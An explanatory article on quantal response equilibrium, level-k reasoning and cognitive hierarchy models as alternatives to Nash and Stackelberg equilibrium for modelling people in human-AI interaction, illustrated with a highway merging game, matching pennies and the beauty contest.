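# Quantal response and level-k reasoning as models of people in human-AI interaction

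## What does an AI model assume about people when it uses Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. AI researchers use it when a machine has to act around people, for instance when a self-driving car looks for a gap in traffic or a robot hands someone a mug. To plan its actions, the machine has to predict what the people will choose. Game theory has several rules for predicting behaviour in a game, called solution concepts.

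Most formal work on human-AI interaction uses Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium. Both assume that people never make mistakes and reason as far as the problem requires. Behavioural game theory, which starts from experiments on how people play, offers two main alternatives. Quantal response allows for errors but makes an error less likely the more it would reduce the person's payoff, while level-k reasoning assumes that people think only a few steps ahead.

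### One gap, two vehicles

Suppose an AI car on a slip road and a human driver on the main road are heading for the same gap. These are the two players. Each can go or yield, and each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number for how good that outcome is for them. With invented numbers (the car's payoff first), the game looks like this:

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
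| **Car yields** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a plan for choosing, either pure (always go) or mixed (go with some probability). A choice's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If the driver goes with probability p, the car's expected payoff from going is 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p. Yielding earns 0 whatever the driver does. A best response is a choice with the highest expected payoff, given how likely the others are to make each choice. The car's best response is therefore to go if p is below 1/6 and to yield if p is above it.

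A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both going is not an equilibrium, because either player would do better by yielding. Nor is both yielding, because either could take the gap and earn 2. The two pure equilibria are therefore the car going while the driver yields, and the reverse. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/6 and expects to earn 0, and they crash on average once in every 36 merges.

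A merging game with three equilibria doesn't give a planner the single forecast it needs. Real drivers settle who goes first using information that the payoff table leaves out. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) put nine pairs of people in a simulated merge where neither driver had right of way and they would collide if both held their speed. When neither driver had a head start, the two sides went first about equally often. In five of the ten other set-ups, the same side went first in every trial without a collision, so the cars' positions and speeds determined which equilibrium the drivers reached.

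Stackelberg equilibrium removes the ambiguity differently, by having one player, the leader, commit first. The other, the follower, observes the commitment and responds optimally, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. If the car commits to yielding, the driver goes and the car earns 0. If the car commits to going, the driver yields, because yielding earns the driver 0 and going earns −10. The car then earns 2, so it commits to going. Letting the car commit to a probability of going doesn't change this result, because the driver yields as long as the car goes at least 1/6 of the time, and the car then earns most by always going. At exactly 1/6, the driver is indifferent. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, note that researchers commonly assume the follower breaks such ties in the leader's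 favour.

Driving research uses both concepts. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys models in which a self-driving car assumes that nearby highway drivers will play a Nash equilibrium, and lists Stackelberg games as one of the usual ways to model merging. There is a decent practical case for the Stackelberg assumption. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons not to model a person as solving the full game with a robot: the computation is intractable, the game may have many equilibria, and people do not make everyday decisions that way. Dragan's group instead built a car that assumed the driver would take its plan as fixed and compute a best response to it. Cars that treat people as moving obstacles can wait forever at a busy merge, but this one sometimes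 pulled in ahead of a driver because it predicted that the driver would slow down. In a driving simulator with human participants, it earned significantly more reward than the obstacle-avoiding version.

### What the assumption hides

Now let the driver make mistakes. The car commits to going, the driver should yield, but with probability e the driver goes anyway. Perhaps they misjudge the car's speed, or are looking at the radio. The car's expected payoff is

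2(1 − e) − 10e = 2 − 12e.

At e = 0.05 that is 1.4, so going is still better than yielding. At e = 0.2 it is −0.4, and the car would have done better to yield. The break-even point is e = 1/6. The Stackelberg calculation does not include e, so its result is the same in every case: go, with an expected payoff of 2. AI researchers call this kind of mismatch between a system's model of a person and the person's actual behavior misspecification.

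The threshold of one driver in six failing to yield is that high because the crash payoff is mild. If the crash payoff is −C instead of −10, committing to go stops being worthwhile at e = 2/(2 + C), which is about one driver in 500 when C = 1,000. In the Delft simulator, 28 of the 990 trials (2.8%) ended in a collision, although a crash meant a 20-second penalty, longer than the trial itself. This rate is not an estimate of e, since neither driver had committed to anything. But if e were that large, going would be a mistake once the harm from a crash exceeded about 34 times the benefit of merging first, and real crashes are far worse than that.

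Two considerations weaken this point. First, unlike a player in the one-shot table, Dragan's car executes only the first step of its plan, observes the driver, and plans again, so it may have time to brake when the driver fails to slow down. Second, e is unlikely to stay fixed as the stakes rise, since people tend to take more care when a mistake could kill them. The basic idea of quantal response is that errors depend on the stakes in this way.

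A driver can also refuse the follower's role. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) explicitly makes the simplifying assumptions that its robot car has access to the human's cost function and that the human responds to the car's actions without trying to influence them. But a driver who speeds up to close the gap is trying to influence the car. If the driver and the car both act as leader, neither yields. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, later work on the same simulator data, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) argue that merging is reciprocal, with each driver signalling through speed and position, and that the usual game-theoretic model of rational players who do not communicate is known to be wrong for merging.

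### Two assumptions inside Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium assumes two things about people, either of which can be false while the other holds. It assumes that people respond optimally to their beliefs, so the driver picks the best response to whatever they expect the car to do. It also assumes that those beliefs are correct. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, calls this second assumption "rational expectations" and considers it far stronger than the assumption that individual decisions are rational.

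*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) proves that in a two-player game, the players' expectations about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. The last condition is hard to meet when a human driver and an automated car merge. The driver would have to know what the car's software predicts the driver will do, and the software would need a correct model of what the driver expects the car to do.

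People might still reach equilibrium without working any of this out. Crawford says players can learn from many similar games until their expectations match what others do, and where that has happened, equilibrium often predicts behavior well. Players can also reason their way to equilibrium the first time they play, but he regards this as much more fragile, because even people who can follow the reasoning may doubt that others can. Commuters have plenty of practice merging with other commuters, but it is less clear how much of that practice carries over to merging with a car driven by software. Crawford warns that researchers tend to overestimate how often people have had close enough precedents to learn from.

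Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, tested both assumptions. They had 141 people play 13 games with three options each, over several rounds with changing opponents, and paid them both for their choices and for accurately predicting their opponents' choices. Only 63.8% of choices were best responses to the player's own stated belief, while 25.6% were second-best and 10.6% were the worst available. In all 13 games, the average belief also differed from the average choice. In one game, the only symmetric Nash equilibrium has everyone choosing the same option, but players chose it 7% of the time and on average expected 13%. Some of the apparent failures to best-respond may come from people reporting their beliefs inaccurately. The gap between beliefs and choices is harder to explain away, especially because players saw their opponent's choice after each round.

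The two main behavioural models each drop one of these assumptions. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose noisily but still have correct beliefs about one another, including how noisy their choices are. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) describes it as Nash equilibrium with the requirement of optimal choice relaxed. In basic level-k reasoning, players respond optimally to beliefs about the others that may be wrong, because they have followed "what will they think I will do" for only a step or two.

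At the merge, what a designer should do depends on why the driver failed to yield. One driver may mean to yield but go by accident, while another may go on purpose, convinced that AI cars always brake. Both can cause the same crash, but a clearer signal from the car might change the second driver's mind and would do little for the first, who already had the right belief.

Unlike Nash equilibrium, Stackelberg equilibrium doesn't require the follower to have correct beliefs about what the leader will do, because the follower sees what the leader has committed to. If the follower is a driver and the leader is a car, this assumes that the driver sees the car's movement and reads it as a commitment. The model then depends almost entirely on the follower responding optimally and on the leader knowing the follower's payoffs well enough to predict that response. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg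 Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) replaces the optimal response with a quantal response because human followers may not be fully rational.

### What an AI system needs a human model for

At the merge the two players want different things, but much of the work on AI alignment concerns a case where they want the same thing and only one of them knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game, a cooperative game in which a human knows the goal and an AI must infer it from the human's actions. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a goal parameter θ. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible goals and revises it as it watches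 the human. The best pair of strategies is well defined, but it presumes that human and robot could coordinate perfectly before the human learns the goal, and the 2016 paper notes that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game in practice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes such solutions as ones in which the human often acts partly to teach, and the robot interprets the human's actions as deliberate hints.

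Between the merge and the assistance game, a model of the human does four jobs for an AI system:

- It predicts behaviour, such as whether the driver will brake.
- It helps choose the AI's own action, since the value of going depends on that prediction.
- It lets the AI infer goals, by supplying the probability of each human action under each possible goal.
- It shapes the AI's incentives, for instance whether the system expects to do better by accepting a person's correction or by ignoring it.

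Assuming that people never make mistakes can do little harm when a model predicts their actions but ruin its inferences about what they want. Suppose a robot's model gives equal odds that its user wants tea or coffee, and the user reaches for the tea. If the model assumes that people never make mistakes, the probability that the user wants coffee drops to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If the model allows for a wrong reach one time in ten, that probability drops only to 10%, and two later reaches for the coffee raise it to 90%. If users do make mistakes at that rate, the error-free model would still predict the next reach correctly nine times in ten when given the drink the user wants.

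Tasks also differ in how accurate a model of people they need. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022) suggests asking how much an aspect of human behaviour can be simplified before the interaction turns out differently, and concludes that quite simple models may be enough when one car follows another. A more accurate model can even leave the AI worse off. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) studied a leader that receives updated beliefs about the follower partway through a game, after which both re-plan. They proved that the leader can end up better off over the whole game by starting with a wrong model of the follower's best response than with the right one, and they found a non-trivial number of such cases in collision-avoidance simulations.

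*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison of human models across different uses. In its Minecraft game, an AI helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The researchers built eight models of the player and scored each on how well it predicted real people's actions, how well it built alone, and how good an assistant it helped train. Two models that simply pursued the goal as well as they could predicted people badly and built much faster than people do. The best predictor was a network trained to imitate recorded players, but when it built alone, it finished only 41% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, apparently because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted slightly less well, but the best of them finished 75% in the same time, and as a group they seemed to train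 the best assistants. That ranking depends on how accurately the simulations represent people, because the researchers tested the assistants with the other simulated humans. They then tested one assistant, trained with a combined model, with real players, who needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than when they built alone.

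## What is quantal response, and what does its equilibrium predict?

Quantal response replaces the best response with a probability of choosing each option. This probability is higher for options with a higher expected payoff, and it is never zero. So in the merging game, a driver who faces a car committed to going usually yields and earns 0, but sometimes goes and earns −10.

### The logit rule

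Nearly all applications compute the probabilities with one formula, the logit rule. If option a has expected payoff u(a), a person chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, including a. With only two options, the payoff difference Δ settles everything: the better option has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)).

The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly choices depend on payoffs. At λ = 0, every exponential equals 1, so all options are equally likely regardless of payoff. As λ goes to infinity, the largest exponential outgrows the rest and the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, as in best response. Between these extremes, the error rate depends on both λ and the stakes. At λ = 0.2, the driver goes by mistake 12% of the time when a crash costs 10 and 1.8% of the time when it costs 20. At λ = 0.5, the error rate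 is below 1% even when a crash costs 10.

AI researchers use the same formula to model a single person whom a robot is watching or helping. They call it Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution in physics in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Payoff corresponds to negative energy, and λ corresponds to inverse temperature.

The rule causes trouble in practice because its predictions depend on how the modeller divides up the options. This happens because the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the payoffs of those two. If going and yielding are equally good for a driver, the rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If the modeller then splits yielding into "brake" and "lift off the accelerator", each with the same payoff as before, the predicted chance of yielding rises to 2/3, though nothing about the driver has changed.

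### Errors of perception, or a price on precision

The logit rule has two standard derivations. The older one comes from experiments on perception, which are also the starting point of *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005). People asked which of two lights is brighter are seldom wrong when the difference is large, but are close to guessing when it is tiny. Suppose people perceive payoffs in the same way, so that option a seems to be worth u(a) + ε(a)/λ, where ε(a) is a random error, and they pick whichever option seems best. If the errors are independent draws from the same extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. Normally distributed errors give a similar rule called probit.

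The error can represent either a misperception or something the person cares about that the modeller left out. A driver who goes when yielding has the higher payoff in the table may have misjudged the gap, or may be on the way to a hospital.

The other derivation involves no misperception. The person chooses the probabilities themselves, so as to maximise

Σ P(a)u(a) + H(P)/λ, where H(P) = −Σ P(a) log P(a).

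H is the entropy, which is 0 when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) states the same problem with everything multiplied by λ. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another can bring no gain. So u(a) − log P(a)/λ must be the same for every option, which makes P(a) proportional to exp(λu(a)). With payoffs of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, always taking the better option scores 1, while taking it 73% of the time scores 1.31, made up of 0.73 in expected payoff and 0.58 in entropy.

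One reason someone might value entropy is that choosing precisely takes effort. *Homogeneity Bias* mentions work in which logit choice arises because players must make an effort to carry out any strategy they want, and they weigh that effort against the payoff. Both derivations give the same probabilities, so choices from a single decision can't show which is right. The difference still matters for interpreting a surprising choice. The person may have slipped, had a preference missing from the model, or overlooked a detail that wasn't worth their attention.

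### From one person's noise to an equilibrium

Quantal response describes one person and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. That is enough for the driver watching a committed car. But when two people choose at the same time, each one's expected payoffs depend on how noisy the other is, and each may allow for that. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for this case. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning a pattern of behaviour that is reproduced when all players respond noisily to one another. The paper proves that such a point exists. It also proves that logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero, and that in almost every game this limit singles out one Nash equilibrium.

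A version of matching pennies shows how far the two concepts can differ. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, but Row cares much more about one of the matches (Row's payoff first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let q be the probability that Row plays Up and p the probability that Column plays Left. On average, Up earns Row 9p and Down earns 1 − p, while Left earns Column 1 − q and Right earns q. The game has no pure equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. In the Nash equilibrium, both players must therefore be indifferent between their two actions. Row is indifferent when p = 0.1, and Column is indifferent when q = 0.5.

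Noisy players would not stay there. An indifferent player who follows the logit rule picks each option half the time, so Column would play Left with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. Up would then be worth 4.5 to Row and Down only 0.5, and Row would favour Up. The QRE is the point at which these adjustments stop, where both of the following hold:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10p − 1)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2q)))

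At λ = 1, we can find the equilibrium by alternating between the two equations. If Column starts at p = 0.5, Row responds with q = 0.98. Column then responds with p = 0.28, and Row with q = 0.85. The next values are p = 0.33, q = 0.91 and p = 0.31, and after a few more rounds the probabilities converge to q ≈ 0.89 and p ≈ 0.31.

That shortcut isn't reliable. At λ = 3 the same procedure never settles, and q ends up jumping between about 0.17 and almost 1. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, calls fixed-point iteration the wrong method and instead uses software that follows the path of equilibria as λ changes. Starting from random play at λ = 0, the path here is:

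| λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| ∞ (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Row plays Up half the time at both ends of the table and far more often in the middle. Any mixture of Nash equilibrium and random play would leave Row at 0.5, so QRE is not such a mixture.

The bulge comes from Row's own payoff. In the Nash equilibrium, Row's probabilities must keep Column indifferent, so they depend only on Column's payoffs. If the 9 were changed to 4 or 9,000, Row would still play Up half the time, and only Column's behaviour would change. In a QRE, Row also responds to Row's own payoff from Up. At λ = 1, cutting the 9 to 4 lowers the probability of Up from 0.89 to about 0.72, and cutting it to 1 makes the game symmetric and brings both players' probabilities to 0.5. Most people would expect Row to play Up more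 often when its prize is larger. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) reports that this happens in experiments of this kind, where row players tend to favour the option with the large prize.

Noise can even reverse the direction of a prediction. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member pays a cost to help. With a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, each person in the symmetric Nash equilibrium volunteers so much less often as the group grows that the chance of nobody helping rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. In the experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe in their 2018 primer, that chance fell steadily over the same range. QRE can account for this. Volunteering never costs more than 0.2, so at the λ they fitted, each person still volunteers at least about a tenth of the time,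 and in a large enough group somebody almost certainly will.

QRE keeps the assumption that players' beliefs are correct, so Column has to expect Row to play Up 89% of the time. QRE also treats the players' errors as independent, an assumption that Zhao and colleagues drop in their correlated version.

### Estimating λ

Nothing in the theory gives a value for λ. Researchers estimate it from observed choices, usually by maximum likelihood. For each candidate λ they compute the QRE and ask how probable it makes the data, using

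log L(λ) = Σ n(a) log P(a; λ),

where n(a) is the number of times players chose option a, and the sum covers both players' options. The estimate is the λ with the highest total.

McKelvey and Palfrey did this for an experiment by Jack Ochs, who had people play the game above for 52 periods with a 4 in place of the 9. Turocy repeated the calculation and got the same values of λ, with payoffs measured in 1982 US cents:

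| Periods | Up, observed | Left, observed | Estimated λ | Up, fitted | Left, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The fit for periods 33–48 is nearly perfect, whereas Nash equilibrium, which predicts Up 50% of the time and Left 20%, would have missed both figures by about ten percentage points. But the last row, which covers four periods, doesn't mean that players had become perfectly rational. Given how often Column played Left in those periods, Up had a higher expected payoff for Row than Down, yet Row played Down more often. Column also favoured the option with the lower expected payoff. No positive λ produces that pattern, so the procedure returned whichever end of the path came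 closest. Turocy also tried a quicker method, which calculates each option's expected payoff from the observed frequencies and fits λ to those payoffs without solving for an equilibrium. It gave λ = 0 for the same four periods.

Even when people follow the model, small samples give poor estimates of λ. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each, with a true λ of 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates were right on average, but they ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell outside 1.05 to 1.88.

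The value of λ also depends on the unit of the payoffs. Because λ multiplies payoffs, a λ of 1.85 with payoffs in cents is the same as a λ of 185 with payoffs in dollars. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, point out that adding a constant to every payoff leaves a logit QRE unchanged, but multiplying every payoff by a constant does not. They consider this a problem because standard utility theory treats the original and multiplied payoffs as equivalent. The dependence on scale makes sense only if people play differently when more is at stake.

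Under the logit rule, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so in the matching-pennies game Row should go from playing Up 89% of the time to 61%. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested predictions of this kind in similar games and found little support for them. Goeree and colleagues mention another experiment, in which stakes rose from a few dollars to several hundred and choices became no less variable. A power rule, which replaces exp(λu(a)) with u(a) raised to the power λ, fitted those data better. Under the power rule, multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the predicted choices, but payoffs have to be positive.

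Suppose a designer estimates a driver's λ as 0.2 from merges in which a crash lowers the driver's payoff by 10 and drivers wrongly go 12% of the time. If the designer keeps that λ and raises the loss from a crash to 100, the logit rule predicts about one mistaken merge in 500 million, far fewer than real drivers make.

Differences between people add to the problem because, as *Homogeneity Bias* notes, researchers typically fit one λ to a whole pool of players. If half the pool always takes the better of two options and the other half chooses at random, the pool chooses the better one 75% of the time. When that option pays 1 more than the alternative, the best single λ is about 1.1. If the payoff difference then doubles, the model with this λ predicts 90%, but the pool still chooses the better option 75% of the time. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey found that the model fit their data significantly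 better once they let λ differ between players.

The same λ can sometimes be used in more than one game. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues set λ = 0.4 for two games that the same experimenters had run with the same matching procedure. In a prisoner's dilemma, QRE predicted about 22% cooperation, and players cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds. In a coordination game, QRE predicted that players would choose their less favoured option about 39% of the time, compared with 25% in Nash equilibrium, and they chose it 37% of the time. But Goeree and colleagues also warn that there is no reason in advance to expect a λ that works in one experiment to work in another with different subjects and payments. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) describes mixed results from the wider literature. One error distribution was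 enough to explain how play shifted between versions of the traveller's dilemma, a pricing-like game. But a formal test on other data rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison across several games found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly. Most studies don't test whether λ carries over, because they estimate a new one for each treatment.

### Could QRE fit any data at all?

That habit makes a good fit less impressive than it looks. The general definition of QRE creates a more basic problem, because it requires only that perception errors average zero, not that they be logit or even alike across options. Haile and colleagues proved that if the modeller may choose the error distribution freely, QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, provided every option has some chance of being played. This remains true if the errors must be independent across options but may differ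 in distribution, or if they must share a distribution but may be correlated.

For example, suppose option A pays 1 and option B pays 2. People perceive B's payoff correctly, but they overvalue A by 2 nine times in ten and undervalue it by 18 the remaining time. The error on A averages zero, as the definition requires, yet people pick the worse option 90% of the time. Different errors and probabilities could produce any other rate between 0 and 100%.

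If errors can take any form, a perfect fit in one game is no evidence for QRE, however many times people play it. If the payoffs are also unknown, choices in a single game contain no information about the payoffs, which matters to anyone who wants to infer goals from behaviour. Haile and colleagues, who drew both conclusions, objected that researchers had treated fit as confirmation when QRE's predictions depended on extra assumptions about errors. They did not conclude that QRE is false or useless.

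In reply to an early draft, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed regular QRE in their 2005 paper. Instead of describing errors, they put four conditions directly on the response rule:

- **Interiority:** every option has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** small changes in expected payoffs cause small changes in probabilities.
- **Responsiveness:** if one option's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, people choose it more often.
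- **Monotonicity:** an option with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

The logit rule meets all four, and so do many others. The rigged errors above break monotonicity.

These conditions rule out most behaviour in the matching-pennies game without any formula. Row can't favour Down, because Column would then favour Left, which would make Up better for Row. So Row plays Up more than half the time, which means Up must have the higher expected payoff and Column must be playing Left more than 10% of the time. When Row favours Up, Right has the higher expected payoff for Column, so Column plays Left less than half the time. Every regular QRE therefore has Up above 50% and Left between 10% and 50%, a region that covers one fifth of all possible combinations. Logit can reach any point in that region if each player has a separate λ, but only the points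 on one curve through it if both share a single λ.

Regular QRE also preserves the own-payoff effect. Goeree and colleagues proved for a game of this type that raising Row's prize for Up-Left makes Up more frequent and Left less frequent. An experiment in which Row played Up less often when the prize was bigger would count against every regular QRE.

How much regular QRE rules out depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, so regular QRE rules out only cooperation rates above one half. Any lower rate fits some λ.

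Monotonicity is also a claim about how people behave, and it can fail without contrived assumptions. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and people judge the two better ones accurately but misjudge the worst with an error whose standard deviation is about 3. They will choose the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues give a similar example, but say they know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. This seems most likely when one option is much less familiar than the rest.

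Haile and colleagues accept that the four conditions are testable, but they expect more from experiments that change a game and track how play responds. Those tests must also assume that the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change. If it does, improving some of a player's options relative to the others must shift that player's choices towards them. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) later introduced a statistical test of QRE that does not assume a particular error distribution, such as logit.

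## What is level-k reasoning, and how does a cognitive hierarchy differ from it?

Level-k reasoning drops QRE's assumption that players have correct beliefs about what others will do. Instead, each player reasons a few steps from a simple starting point called level-0, a non-strategic rule that usually means choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1, and so on.

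In the merging game, a random level-0 driver goes half the time. Going would earn a level-1 driver 2 − 12 × 0.5 = −4 on average, so a level-1 driver yields. A level-2 driver goes because they expect the other driver to yield, and a level-3 driver yields because they expect the other to go. The game has three Nash equilibria, but the level-k model predicts one action for each level. Two level-2 drivers would crash because each is certain that the other will yield.

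### The beauty contest

The standard illustration is the p-beauty contest. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes nearest to p times the average wins a fixed prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers would pick.

Suppose p = 2/3. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody has a reason to guess above 66.7. If everyone sees this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44.4, and the same reasoning then lowers the limit to 29.6. Repeating this argument without end leads to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0.

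Level-k players stop much sooner. Random level-0 guesses average 50. In a group so large that one guess barely moves the average, a level-1 player guesses 2/3 × 50 = 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 2/3 × 33.3 = 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 166 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18, with p set at 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3. Each group played four rounds, each with a prize of about $13, and saw all the guesses after every round. In the first round with p = 2/3, the average guess was 36.7. Nobody guessed 0 when p was 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% guessed below 10. Almost half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, with few in between, and at most a tenth were at level-3 or beyond. When p was 1/2, the guesses were lower, as the model predicts.

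A player who reasoned all the way to equilibrium would have lost the prize, because the best first-round guess with p = 2/3 was about 25, close to the level-2 guess of 22.2.

Guesses fell toward equilibrium in later rounds mainly because players started from a lower number each time, rather than because they reasoned more deeply. When Nagel measured the steps of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two.

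Clusters of guesses near 33 and 22 don't prove that people compute best responses to lower levels, because someone could also reach 22.2 by ruling out guesses above 66.7, assuming the rest average 33.3, and taking two-thirds of that. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) describes two-person guessing games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed to separate the two methods. In one game, the first player must guess between 300 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the second player's guess. The second must guess between 100 and 900 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's.

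A level-1 second player expects 400, the middle of the first player's range, and guesses 600. A level-2 second player expects the first player to be level-1. That player would expect 500 and guess 350, so the level-2 player guesses 525. A second player who starts by eliminating the first player's bad options finds none, and also guesses 600. In equilibrium the second player guesses 750.

A person's guesses across 16 such games form a pattern that is unlikely to arise by chance. Of 88 people, 43 matched one rule almost exactly in at least seven games: 20 matched level-1, 12 level-2, 3 level-3 and 8 equilibrium. None of the 43 matched an elimination rule. The other 45 people's guesses fit the rules less closely, and a stricter test left 33 of the 88 without a reliable classification.

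Such sorting is much harder in games with only a few options. In a 1994 study, Stahl and Wilson, who introduced level-k models at about the same time as Nagel, had 40 people play ten games with three options each. They confidently classified 18 people as level-2, 8 as level-1 and 9 as noisy equilibrium players. In 1995 they ran a similar experiment but added more types, including a "worldly" type that responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. They then classified 17 people as worldly and only one as level-2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits the data, and they put more trust in studies that also recorded how people reasoned. For example, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta hid the payoffs and tracked which ones people looked up. These searches broadly supported the level-k interpretation of people's choices.

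### Believing in a mixture of lower levels

A level-3 player in the basic model thinks that everyone else is level-2, although that player must have considered levels 0 and 1 on the way. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that players respond to a mixture of all lower levels instead. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose only parameter is its average, τ:

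f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A level-k player knows the relative proportions of the lower levels but ignores the possibility that anyone else reasons as far or further. The player therefore believes that the share of level h is f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) through f(k − 1).

With τ = 1.5, levels 0, 1 and 2 occur in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 1.125. A level-1 player still faces only level-0 and guesses 33.3. A level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are level-0 and 60% are level-1. This gives an expected average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and a guess of 26.7. A level-3 player expects an average of

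(1 × 50 + 1.5 × 33.3 + 1.125 × 26.7) / 3.625 = 35.9

and guesses 23.9.

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Hierarchy guess | Believed share of level-0, in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average | – |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 | 40% |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 | 28% |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 | 24% |

The hierarchy's guesses fall more slowly because its players, however far they reason, expect at least 22% of the others to guess at random, with an average of 50. Level-k guesses keep shrinking towards 0, whereas hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3.

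The two models also differ in whether extra reasoning helps a player. If the players in the table follow the hierarchy, their average is 33.5 and the best guess is 22.3. Each further step of reasoning brings a player closer to that guess. If the same mix of players follows the basic level-k model, the average is 30.3 and the best guess is 20.2. Level-2 players then come closest, and players at level 3 and above guess too low by increasing amounts.

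The difference can reverse a prediction. A level-2 driver in the hierarchy thinks that 40% of other drivers choose at random and 60% yield, and therefore expects the other driver to go with probability 0.2. That is above the break-even point of 1/6, so the level-2 driver yields, whereas in the basic model the level-2 driver goes.

Crawford objects that the hierarchy assumes players have information they are unlikely to have. A level-k player needs to know only the rules of the game, but a hierarchy player must also know τ, the average depth of everyone else's reasoning. In their 2012 survey, Crawford and colleagues said that no study had clearly separated the two models' predicted choices, though data on which payoffs people looked up favoured level-k.

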